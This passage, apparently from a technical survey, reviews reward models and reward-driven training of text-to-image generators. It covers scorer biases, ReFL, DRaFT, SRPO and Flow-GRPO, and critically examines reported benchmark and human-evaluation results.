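Larger reward models generally trained better generators. Increasing the reward model from 1 to 26 billion parameters added 9.9 points for Seedream and 2.9 for FLUX. As with language models, a reward model's accuracy on a test set did not reliably predict how well it trained a generator. The 4-billion-parameter model was less accurate on in-house pairs than the 2-billion one but trained a much better Seedream. Wu, Gao and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar data is the better predictor. Their table supports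 this only loosely, since the 4- and 8-billion models had the same accuracy on public data but gave different results.

The form of the question made a smaller difference. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, replacing a numerical score with the probability of "yes" raised Seedream's result from 80.7 to 81.0, and adding the comparison image raised it to 81.6. Training the reward model on written explanations added another 2 points. All these results measure how well the images match the prompt, which the reward model's criteria also emphasised, so they do not show that people found the images more attractive.

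### Do the scorers penalise detail?

Prompts are usually short, and a good image contains far more than its prompt mentions. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers based on CLIP and BLIP treat this extra content as a mismatch. They approximate the CLIP score as

shared information / √( information in the text × information in the image ).

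Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain image that shows only those 4 units scores 4/√(4 × 4), or 1. A richer image that also shows 5 units of background and texture scores 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. The formula simplifies what CLIP computes, but it explains why better generators might receive lower scores.

The researchers had a language model expand 360,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts and generated a detailed image from each expanded prompt. They then counted how often a scorer rated the detailed image higher than the one the original user had preferred.

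| Scorer | Detailed image scored higher | Agreement with users on the original pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.8% | 64.3% |
| ImageReward | 58.0% | 64.6% |
| HPSv2 | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| PickScore | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| Ba and colleagues' combined model | 100% | 66.4% |

These results support the criticism for CLIP and, to a lesser extent, ImageReward. They do not show that PickScore or HPSv2 usually score detailed images lower, since both scored the detailed image higher in more than 70% of cases. Ba and colleagues labelled the detailed image in each pair as better based on how they had made it, not on human votes.

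A second comparison used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo for both the original and the expanded prompts. The expanded prompts lowered the average ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914 and the CLIP score from 0.340 to 0.326. PickScore barely changed, from 22.03 to 22.01, and the aesthetic score rose. Some of the drop in the other scores could be justified if the longer prompts led the generator away from what the user asked for.

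The proposed remedy combines two models. The first model's score stops rising once an image adequately covers the prompt, so extra detail does not lower it. The second scores the image without the prompt and learns to rank the detailed images highest. Ba and colleagues report that the combination is almost 10 points more accurate than PickScore on average. That gain comes entirely from pairs they labelled according to how the images were made, and on the pairs that users had judged, their model was 8 points less accurate. Its perfect score on the detailed images suggests that it may have learned to recognise how those images were made.

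A small user study gives better support for the remedy. Ten people compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the generator trained with the combined model to the untrained one 67.3% of the time, and to one trained with PickScore 71.4% of the time. They preferred the generator trained with the image-only model to the untrained one slightly more often, 70.9% of the time. Training with the new rewards can therefore produce images that people like, even though these rewards are worse than PickScore at predicting users' original choices.

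### Demographic bias

A scorer can also favour some people in images over others. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how raising an image's reward affects the people in it. They left the generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusted its random starting noise to raise the score. As a control, they did the same with a simple measure of fine detail that was not learned from data.

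In one experiment, the prompts named a person's race and gender and described a harmless activity, such as holding a phone. Raising PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, on average. It also increased exposed skin, and the increase was about 2.3 times as large for women as for men. PickScore's training data, Pick-a-Pic, may be partly responsible, since Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some sexual content remained in it after filtering.

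In another experiment, the prompts named an occupation but no race or gender. The researchers chose starting noise that produced a person of a particular group, then raised the score. The table shows what happened to images that began with a Black person, according to an automatic classifier.

| Score being raised | Still classified as Black | Classified as White |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 15.2% | 80.5% |
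| HPS | 11.9% | 86.1% |
| CLIP | 64.9% | 32.8% |
| PickScore | 90.7% | 8.0% |
| Fine detail (control) | 87.9% | 10.4% |

The control shows that some change occurs regardless of the score, but ImageReward and HPS caused far more. PickScore did not, so not all reward models trained on human choices have this bias. Raising the ImageReward score also changed the classified gender of women to male in more than 39% of cases.

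The scores show similar patterns without any optimisation. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of images that differed mainly in the race and gender of the person shown. ImageReward and HPS ranked images of White people highest on average, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". For occupations, the difference between scores for images of women and men tended to follow the share of women in that job in US employment statistics. An image can therefore score higher because it fits a stereotype, even if its quality is no better.

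The image sets were not perfectly matched, because some pairs also differed in details such as earrings or backgrounds. The race classifier relied on CLIP, which has its own biases. The shifts were measured when optimising the starting noise, and training a generator's weights on the same scores could produce larger or smaller shifts.

Abdel Magid and colleagues call for better data collection and training methods but do not test a remedy. Cleaning up the prompts is unlikely to be enough, because Wu, Hao and colleagues had already rewritten their prompts to reduce bias in style, and HPS still produced the largest shift towards White faces.

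## How does ReFL send a reward's gradient into an image generator?

An image reward model is a neural network, so its score can be traced back through the pixels and into the generator by backpropagation, which computes derivatives by working backwards from the score. Stable Diffusion, for example, denoises a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder network turns the finished latent into pixels. Backpropagation runs through the reward model, the decoder and then the denoising network, and gives a direction in which to adjust each of the generator's weights. A reinforcement learning algorithm receives only the image's score, such as 0.6, while a reward gradient also shows which changes would have raised that score.

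ReFL needs a differentiable reward, so it can't directly use a person's vote or a plain count of objects, which have no gradient. The generator also runs its network dozens of times per image, and ordinary backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every run. ReFL avoids this by differentiating through only one denoising step.

### Judging an image before it is finished

A noisy latent is a mixture, α · clean latent + σ · noise, in which σ shrinks as denoising proceeds. The network predicts the noise, so at any step the generator can skip the remaining steps and jump to an estimate of the finished latent:

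estimate = (noisy latent − σ · predicted noise) / α.

Xu and colleagues made this jump at different points in a 40-step process and scored the results with ImageReward. Before step 15, every image scored low. Between steps 15 and 30, the better images began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. They illustrate this with one prompt and several random starts, so step 30 is a rule of thumb.

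Early estimates are poor because many pictures could have produced the same noisy latent, and the network predicts roughly their average. The formula also magnifies errors when there is a lot of noise. If the predicted noise is off by 0.1, the estimate is off by about 1 near the start (α = 0.1, σ = 0.995), by 0.075 when α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, and by 0.01 near the end (α = 0.995, σ = 0.1).

### The algorithm

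ReFL repeats the following cycle:

1. Update the generator on a batch of captioned images, using the ordinary pretraining loss.
2. Take a batch of prompts, draw random noise for each, and pick a random step from the last ten.
3. Denoise as far as that step without storing anything for backpropagation.
4. Run the chosen step with gradients switched on, and jump to the estimated finished latent.
5. Decode it into an image and score it with the reward model.
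6. Turn the score into a loss, backpropagate it through the reward model, the decoder and the one denoising step, and update the generator.

Xu and colleagues trained on eight GPUs, using 64 captioned images and 64 prompts per cycle. They multiplied the reward loss by 0.001 and kept the pretraining updates because the generator otherwise overfitted quickly to the reward.

The gradient in step 6 is computed with the noisy latent held fixed, so it leaves out the weights' effect on all the earlier steps. Xu and colleagues therefore describe ReFL as an approximation of RLHF that needs a firmer theoretical basis.

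Xu and colleagues chose a random late step because training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results. They don't explain why, but one possible reason, judging from the arithmetic above, is that the last step can barely change the image. However, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained on the last step alone without this trouble and found that it performed about as well as ReFL. They trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which may have kept the training stable. The random step is therefore probably a useful precaution in Xu and colleagues' setup but not necessary in general.

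### A misprint in the loss

The published reward loss is λ · ReLU(r), where r is the reward, λ is 0.001, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Minimising this loss would push positive scores down to zero and leave negative ones alone, but ReFL is meant to raise scores. Training did raise the average ImageReward score, so the formula is almost certainly a misprint.

*LeapAlign* (2026), a later method, uses the loss max(0, c − r), where c is a threshold and r is the image's score. It credits this form to Xu and colleagues, so this is probably what they meant. If c is 2, an image that scores 0.5 has a loss of 1.5, and training pushes its score up. An image that scores 2.3 has a loss of zero and no further effect, so training doesn't keep pushing scores to extremes. Clark and colleagues' pseudocode has a similar slip, since it subtracts the reward's gradient although their text describes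 gradient ascent.

### What ReFL gained on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Xu and colleagues compared ReFL with three methods that use the reward model only to select or weight training images. All of them started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used ImageReward as the reward model.

Dataset filtering, from *Human Preference Score*, generates several images per prompt and keeps the best and worst. It trains the generator on both, adding "Weird image." to the prompts of the worst ones so that the generator associates their flaws with that phrase. Reward weighting trains on all the generated images and multiplies each one's loss by its reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The generator learns less from poor images this way, but it still learns from almost all of them. RAFT generates ten images for each prompt, trains on the best one, and repeats with the new generator.

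People ranked the resulting images for 466 prompts from real users and 90 prompts designed to be difficult. The table gives each method's win rate against the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Real-user prompts | Designed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9% | 33.0% |
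| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% |

ReFL's improvement over the original model is too large to be chance, but its lead over dataset filtering is doubtful. In direct comparisons, people preferred ReFL to dataset filtering only 52% of the time. The reported win totals imply about 370 decided comparisons per pair of methods, and with that many, two equally good methods could easily produce a 52% result.

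The poor results for reward weighting and RAFT are weaker evidence against those methods than they appear in the table. Xu and colleagues, who developed ReFL, ran the comparison and used the same learning rate for every method, which may not have suited them all. Reward weighting's developers had tested it on simple prompts about colours, counts and backgrounds, where it helped. RAFT's developers had proposed a regulariser to prevent overfitting, but Xu and colleagues do not mention using one in their RAFT runs. It is also unclear who judged the images. Xu and colleagues write that the evaluation followed an earlier one, in which the researchers themselves had ranked the images.

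A further test compared ReFL with best-of-64 sampling from the untrained generator. The results below are for real-user prompts, again against Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Reward model | ReFL win rate | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 52.9% | 67.2% |
| PickScore | 56.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageReward | 58.4% | 73.3% |

With ImageReward, the average score rose from 0.11 to 0.61 under ReFL and to 1.34 under best-of-64 selection. ReFL's gain was therefore about two-fifths of the gain from selection alone. Xu and colleagues also quote the 58.4% figure with their released code.

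### DRaFT and AlignProp: backpropagating through more steps

ReFL scores an estimate of the image and backpropagates through one denoising step. DRaFT, a method from Clark and colleagues at Google DeepMind, scores the finished image and backpropagates through all 50 steps. Two techniques made this fit in memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Gradient checkpointing stores only the latent at each step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass, which saves memory but requires more computation.

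*AlignProp*, developed at about the same time, used the same two techniques. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), checkpointing cut memory use from 512 to 15 gigabytes, so full backpropagation fit on a single GPU. Its developers later withdrew the paper and merged it into a paper on video generators, according to the reference list of *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026).

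Backpropagating through every step worked badly. AlignProp's generator produced the same image whatever the prompt, until its developers began stopping the backward pass at a random step. Clark and colleagues found that full backpropagation could make the gradients explode. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by another matrix at every step, so small increases compound. If each step enlarged the gradient by 10%, 50 steps would enlarge it 117 times. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) measured this kind of growth in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

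Clark and colleagues therefore tried backpropagating through only the last K steps, and K = 1 gave the most reward per unit of computation. They then developed a variant, DRaFT-LV, which adds a little fresh noise to several copies of each finished image, removes it with gradients switched on, and sums the gradients. Using two copies roughly doubled training efficiency and added about 10% to the computation. DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast as ReFL.

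All these methods were much faster than reinforcement learning. On 45 prompts, each the name of an animal, DRaFT raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method for image generators. The images improved at first, but with longer training the generator produced very similar high-scoring pictures.

LoRA lets a developer reduce the effect of the training afterwards. Multiplying the added matrices by a number between 0 and 1 gives a generator between the original and the trained one, and adding together matrices trained on different rewards combines their effects.

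### SRPO: training the early steps

The early denoising steps determine an image's layout, and the late ones refine its texture and colour. ReFL and DRaFT-LV apply the reward only at late steps, where a generator can raise its score by changing texture and colour. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train the early steps as well.

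SRPO starts with a finished image and adds noise to it. The training program generates this noise, so subtracting all of it would recover the original image exactly, however noisy the mixture. The program subtracts most of the noise and leaves the generator to predict the small remainder. The recovered image is then clear enough to score even at very early steps, and it still depends on the generator's weights, so the reward has a gradient with respect to them.

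SRPO also changes the reward to the difference between two scores for the same image, one with desirable words such as "Realistic photo" added to the prompt and one with undesirable words such as "CG Render". Reward models have biases that don't depend on the prompt. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple ones, and ImageReward overexposed areas. Such a bias raises both scores, so the subtraction removes much of it.

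The Tencent team tested SRPO on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter flow-matching model, with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Trained annotators and experts graded images for 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The table shows the percentage of images graded "excellent" (the top grade), the average reward and the training time. DanceGRPO is a reinforcement learning method.

| Method | HPSv2.1 score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | GPU-hours |
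|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 480 |
| Early-step training with the ordinary reward | 0.294 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 | 5.3 |

Most of SRPO's very large lead seems to come from the new reward, since early-step training with the ordinary reward did worse overall than no reward training. Shen and colleagues still have some evidence that training on early steps is safer. In a test on 200 prompts, annotators compared images from generators trained on the early steps, the late steps or all of them, and marked the worst image if it looked oversaturated, too smooth or short of detail. They marked images from the generator trained only on late steps significantly more often.

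The HPSv2.1 score did not change under SRPO, so anyone relying on it would have missed the improvement. However, the team steered the reward towards realism and detail, then asked annotators to grade those same qualities. The results show that SRPO can push a generator in a chosen direction, but they are weaker evidence that users in general would prefer its images for every kind of prompt.

Shen and colleagues used their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV to get the results for those methods. Their ReFL raised the HPSv2.1 score by 0.009, while a later team's ReFL raised it by 0.091 with the same generator and reward model. Shen and colleagues' version may have been trained much less, so its result is a poor guide to what ReFL can do when fully trained.

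### Work from 2026

That later team was Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*. They wanted the reward model to see the finished image, as in DRaFT, without a long backward pass. In a flow-matching model, the finished latent equals the starting noise minus a sum of small moves, one per step:

finished latent = starting noise − (h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_N v_N),

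where v is the velocity predicted at a step and h is the size of that step. The simplest of their three methods, FlowBP-Sparse, generates an image without gradients and saves every velocity. It then recomputes a few randomly chosen velocities with gradients switched on and treats the rest as constants. The sum still gives exactly the same image, and memory use depends only on how many velocities are recomputed. No gradient passes from one step to another, so nothing can compound.

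LeapAlign instead replaces the whole process with two long jumps, keeping one connection between them. Wang and colleagues found that LeapAlign's training could break down when the jumps were inaccurate. Their FlowBP-Lagrange makes the jumps more accurate by using velocities from several steps in each jump.

The table shows results on FLUX.1-dev. HPSv2.1 was the training reward.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval |
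|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.302 | 22.59 | 1.01 | 63.3 |
| ReFL | 0.393 | 23.69 | 1.39 | 65.9 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.390 | 23.63 | 1.39 | 68.3 |
| LeapAlign | 0.406 | 23.62 | 1.44 | 67.4 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.413 | 23.78 | 1.49 | 69.9 |

ReFL achieved about four-fifths of the best method's gain on the training reward, but only two-fifths of its gain on GenEval, which uses a detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. The GenEval gains are more convincing evidence because nobody trained on that benchmark. About half of FlowBP-Lagrange's gain came from matching attributes to the right objects, where accuracy rose from 40% to 60%. But all these measures are automatic, and Shen and colleagues' results show how far reward scores and human grades can diverge. The team also used a threshold of 0.55 in its loss to discourage extreme scores, but no model averaged above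 0.44 on any of the three generators, so the threshold can rarely have had an effect.

Researchers still use single-step ReFL. *CRAFT* (2026), which trains a generator to reproduce particular people or objects from reference pictures, uses it because its stability and low memory use suit very large models. For video, decoding takes up much of the computation. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) scores the latent directly instead of decoding it, and trains at least 1.4 times faster than ReFL on decoded frames.

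There is less evidence about released products. *RewardDance* applied ReFL to ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 in its experiments, but it does not show how ByteDance trained the version it offers to users.

### Do reward gradients make hacking easier?

A gradient points toward the change that raises the score fastest, which may be a pixel pattern that people find ugly or hardly notice. Clark and colleagues even used DRaFT to make adversarial examples, images designed to fool a network. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), ReFL quickly raised the ImageReward score and then filled its images with excessive detail and fine-grained noise. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* that the 2024 paper's researchers suspected direct access to the gradient makes such hacking easier, and proposed reinforcement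 learning as a more robust alternative.

Hong and colleagues' experiments show that training without the reward's gradient does not solve the problem. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro by reinforcement learning, and it produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs under every reward they tried.

A fair test would compare reward gradients and reinforcement learning at the same level of reward, because images start to deteriorate sooner under a method that raises reward faster. Shen and colleagues' table comes close to such a test. ReFL and DRaFT-LV, which use reward gradients, and DanceGRPO, which uses reinforcement learning, ended with HPSv2.1 scores between 0.296 and 0.298. Annotators rated 3.1% of ReFL's images excellent overall, 4.7% of DRaFT-LV's and 3.7% of DanceGRPO's. All three did worse than the untrained generator, but DanceGRPO took 20 to 30 times as many GPU-hours as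 the gradient methods. On this evidence, reward gradients lead to hacking sooner, but the hacking is not clearly worse at a given reward. Developers who use them need to check the images early and be ready to stop training.

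## How does reinforcement learning train an image generator by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning needs only the reward's value, whereas ReFL also needs its gradient. The generator makes a batch of images, a scorer rates them, and training makes the random choices that produced the higher-scoring images more likely. The scorer can be any program that returns a number, such as an object detector that counts giraffes or a function that measures the image's file size.

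Since the probability of a finished image is too hard to compute, PPO and GRPO treat each denoising step as a separate decision with its own probability.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and sometimes receives a reward. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes denoising in these terms.

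| Term | Meaning in denoising |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt, the step number and the current noisy image |
| Action | The next, slightly less noisy image |
| Policy | The generator's probability distribution over next images |
| Reward | The score of the finished image, given after the last step, and zero before that |

A standard diffusion sampler draws the next image from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The network predicts the mean μ, and the sampler adds random noise with a fixed standard deviation σ. The log probability of a particular next image is

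log p(x_next | x_now, prompt) = −|x_next − μ|² / (2σ²) + constant.

The probability of a whole path from noise to image is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The direction that raises the average reward, called the policy gradient, is the average over sampled paths of

r · (sum over steps of ∇ log p(x_next | x_now, prompt)),

where r is the reward and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the generator's weights. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so there is no need to differentiate it.

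Suppose the predicted mean for one pixel at one step is 0.50 and the sampler draws 0.58. Training moves the mean towards 0.58 if the finished image scores above average, and away from it if the image scores below average. A single image gives very little evidence about a single pixel, because thousands of other random draws affected the same score, so the useful changes add up only over many images. This helps explain why DRaFT, which uses the reward's gradient, learned much faster than DDPO, the trial-and-error method that Black and colleagues developed.

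### DDPO

Black and colleagues applied denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps. In each round, they generated 256 images and compared each image's reward with the running average for its prompt. They then made four updates with PPO's clipped objective. They had to use a very narrow clipping range, with ε at 0.0001, compared with 0.2 for InstructGPT.

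The rewards tested included two based on file size. Captions rarely mention file size, so a user can't ask for it in a prompt. When the reward favoured small files, the generator removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left. When it favoured large files, the generator added fine noise and sharp edges, and eventually produced only noise. When the reward was the LAION aesthetic score, the generator went from making realistic pictures to making artistic drawings.

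Training for the aesthetic score used the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The score also rose for 38 animals not used in training and, to a lesser extent, for 50 everyday objects such as toasters.

Another reward measured how well an image matched its prompt. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the image, and a second program measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered. The prompts combined the 45 animals with three activities. The original generator never succeeded at some of these prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably have failed because no attempt would have earned a high reward, but what the generator learned from other animals carried over. Most images also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that the original training data may have shown animals doing such things mainly in cartoons,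 or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily.

Generators trained with DDPO also learned to fool LLaVA. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator added text resembling that number to the image. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. The team had no automatic safeguard against such failures, so they looked through the saved versions of each model and took their example images from the last version before the model deteriorated.

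DDPO clearly outperformed reward-weighted training on file size and aesthetics. Collecting fresh images more often improved reward-weighted training, but not enough to match DDPO.

### DPOK

In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently developed nearly the same method and added a KL penalty. The KL divergence between two models' finished images is too hard to compute, so they penalised the sum of the divergences across all steps. They proved that this sum is never smaller than the divergence between the finished images, so two models that make nearly the same changes at every step must produce nearly the same range of images. The penalty may be stricter than necessary, because models can also produce the same range of images through different changes.

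One team used ImageReward to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 prompts from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 prompts from DrawBench, a set of varied test prompts. The aesthetic score, which was not part of the reward, rose by only 0.04 on both sets. Training therefore raised the score it targeted without making the images less attractive by this measure. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, because the team tested the generator on its training prompts with its training reward.

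In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues used DPOK to train a separate generator for each of four prompts, including "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park", and compared the results with reward-weighted training on the same number of images. Eight human raters preferred DPOK's images for both quality and match to the prompt. Without the KL penalty, the green rabbits had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes.

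In another test, the original generator drew whiskey-related pictures for the prompt "Four roses", because Four Roses is a brand of bourbon. After training on that prompt, it drew flowers.

Black and colleagues trained a single model on DPOK's four prompts without a KL penalty and got higher ImageReward scores than Fan and colleagues had published. The two teams used different training settings, so the comparison does not show that the penalty lowered scores. For the wolves prompt, DDPO's aesthetic score began to fall before the model had scored 25,000 images.

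### Flow-GRPO: making a deterministic generator explore

By 2025, many of the best open image generators were flow-matching models. A diffusion sampler usually adds fresh noise at every step, but a flow-matching model normally follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), a rule that fixes the direction of movement at every point, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image. This limits trial and error, and it also means that calculating the probability of each step takes a lot of computation.

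Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both problems by replacing the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds random noise during generation. The noise changes the path each image takes, but they constructed the SDE so that the noisy images have the same distribution at every moment as under the ODE.

The flow model mixes a clean image with noise:

x_t = (1 − t) · image + t · noise,

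so t is 1 for pure noise and 0 for a finished image. The network predicts the velocity v, which is the noise minus the image. The ordinary rule for a step of size h is

x_{t−h} = x_t − h · v,

and Flow-GRPO's rule is

x_{t−h} = x_t − h · [ v + (σ_t² / 2t) · (x_t + (1 − t) · v) ] + σ_t · √h · ε,

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise and σ_t sets its strength. Liu and colleagues write the same rule with a negative time step.

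The expression x_t + (1 − t) · v is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image. Flow-GRPO therefore removes more of the old noise than an ordinary step does, and adds new noise to replace it. If t is 0.5, h is 0.1 and σ_t is 0.7, an ordinary step reduces the noise from 0.50 to 0.40. The extra term lowers it further to 0.351, and the new noise has a standard deviation of 0.221. The standard deviation of the combined noise is the square root of the sum of the two squares, or 0.415, which is close to the intended 0.40.

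The match is exact only for infinitely small steps. With a step size of 0.025, as in 40 equal steps, the result is 0.476 instead of the target 0.475. Large steps near the end are less accurate. With the team's noise setting, a step from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves about 0.13 instead of 0.1, so images made in a few steps look noisy.

Liu and colleagues derived the extra term from the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a probability distribution changes over time under a given rule of movement. They required the ODE and the SDE to change the distribution in the same way. The solution involves the gradient of the log probability of the noisy images. For this kind of model, this gradient can be calculated directly from v, without a second network.

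Each step is now a Gaussian draw with a known mean and standard deviation, as in DDPO. The KL penalty at each step is simple to compute because it is proportional to the squared difference between the velocities predicted by the policy and the reference model.

### How much noise, and how many steps?

Flow-GRPO sets the noise strength to

σ_t = a · √(t / (1 − t)),

where a is a constant that the developer chooses. With a at 0.7, σ_t is 2.1 when t is 0.9, 0.7 when t is 0.5 and 0.23 when t is 0.1. Most of the exploration therefore happens early, while the generator is settling the layout.

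In tests on writing text in images, the reward rose slowly when the noise level a was 0.1, because the images for each prompt were too similar. It rose faster as a increased to 0.7, but raising a to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Higher noise levels ruined the images so badly that every reward was zero and training failed.

For each prompt, the generator makes 24 images, and GRPO scores each one against the rest of the group. A group would take 960 denoising steps at the model's usual 40 steps per image. Liu and colleagues used 10 steps per image during training, which reduced the total to 240, and returned to 40 for testing. This made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Using 5 steps was not consistently faster and sometimes slowed training.

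Images made in 10 steps have blurred details and shifted colours, but they can still be used for training because GRPO only requires comparing images within a group. This works as long as the better rough image in a group would usually also be better when finished, which is plausible for the number of objects in a picture and less certain for fine texture.

### What GenEval measures

GenEval, released in 2023, checks whether an image contains what the prompt describes. An object detector finds the objects, and a program checks their number, colours and positions. The benchmark has six kinds of task: one object, two objects, counting, colours, position, and attribute binding (giving each object its own colour). Typical prompts are "four giraffes", "a bench left of a bear" and "a brown giraffe and a white stop sign". The overall score is the average accuracy across the six tasks.

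The benchmark does not measure beauty or realism. An ugly picture with four recognisable giraffes passes, and a beautiful one with five fails.

### What Flow-GRPO gained

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards. For GenEval, they generated training prompts with the benchmark's scripts and removed any that matched the test prompts or differed only in the order of the objects. The reward gave partial credit, so an image with three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75.

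For text rendering, the prompts asked for a sign with certain words on it. The reward started at 1 and fell by the number of character edits needed to correct the text divided by the length of the intended text, to a minimum of zero. A sign that read "OPEM" instead of "OPEN" would earn 0.75. The third reward was PickScore.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval accuracy | 0.63 | 0.95 |
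| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

The gains are large. If one image leads another by 1.59 points on PickScore, the Bradley-Terry formula used to train PickScore gives it an 83% chance of being preferred. But all three tests used the same scorer and the same kind of prompt as the training. The GenEval result shows that the generator learned to satisfy GenEval's detector on new prompts, not just memorised ones, but it doesn't show a general ability to follow instructions.

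The team also checked for side effects by using models that had not supplied the reward to score images generated from DrawBench prompts. One of these, the vision-language model DeQA, rates visible flaws such as blur and distortion.

| Trained on | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
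| Text rendering | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

Training on GenEval or text rendering slightly lowered the two scores that depend only on the image and raised the two that also depend on the prompt. Training on PickScore raised all four, but this is less impressive because these scorers partly overlap with PickScore. All of these runs used a KL penalty. Runs without it reached similar rewards, but their images were worse or less varied.

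Liu and colleagues also found that Flow-GRPO reached higher rewards than DPO, reward-weighted training and imitating the best image in each group. A version of DPO that kept generating new images during training came closest, which fits the evidence from language models that fresh comparisons help.

### Does the training carry over to new prompts?

In one test, Liu and colleagues trained the model on 60 classes of object and tested it on 20 others. GenEval accuracy on the unseen classes rose from 0.64 to 0.90. In another, they trained the model to draw two, three or four objects and then asked for five or six. Accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48.

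T2I-CompBench++ is a better check because its objects and relationships differ substantially from GenEval's. The team tested the GenEval-trained model on it without further training.

| T2I-CompBench++ category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Position in the picture | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
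| Number of objects | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Other relationships | 0.315 | 0.320 |

The score for positioning objects in the picture nearly doubled. GenEval tests this skill, and it had the largest share of the training prompts. Scores for counting and colour, which the model was also trained on, improved less. Scores for texture and relationships other than position, which GenEval does not cover, hardly changed. This suggests that training carries over to new objects much better than to new kinds of request.

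In 2025, Liu and colleagues also compared their model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.84 on GenEval against their model's 0.95. The comparison favours Flow-GRPO, which had trained on GenEval-style prompts with the benchmark's detector as its reward. It does not show that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had become the better generator overall, or how it would compare with the leading generators of late 2026.

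### Which steps deserve the credit?

DanceGRPO, another 2025 method, also applies GRPO to flow-matching models by replacing the ODE with an SDE. In *DenseGRPO*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO share the weakness of scoring only the finished image and applying that result equally to every step that produced it.

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this is a problem. One is that early steps settle the layout and late steps settle the detail. Broad shapes in natural images are much stronger than fine details, so they emerge from the noise first. For any given level of detail, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to ((1 − t)/t)², which is about 0.01 when t is 0.9, 1 when t is 0.5 and 81 when t is 0.1.

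The other problem is that a bad step can still lead to a good final image. If an early step gives an object the wrong colour and a later step corrects it, Flow-GRPO reinforces both. In an example from Savani and colleagues, two images for the same prompt finished with rescaled PickScore rewards of about 0.90, but their estimated rewards had dropped at different points during generation.

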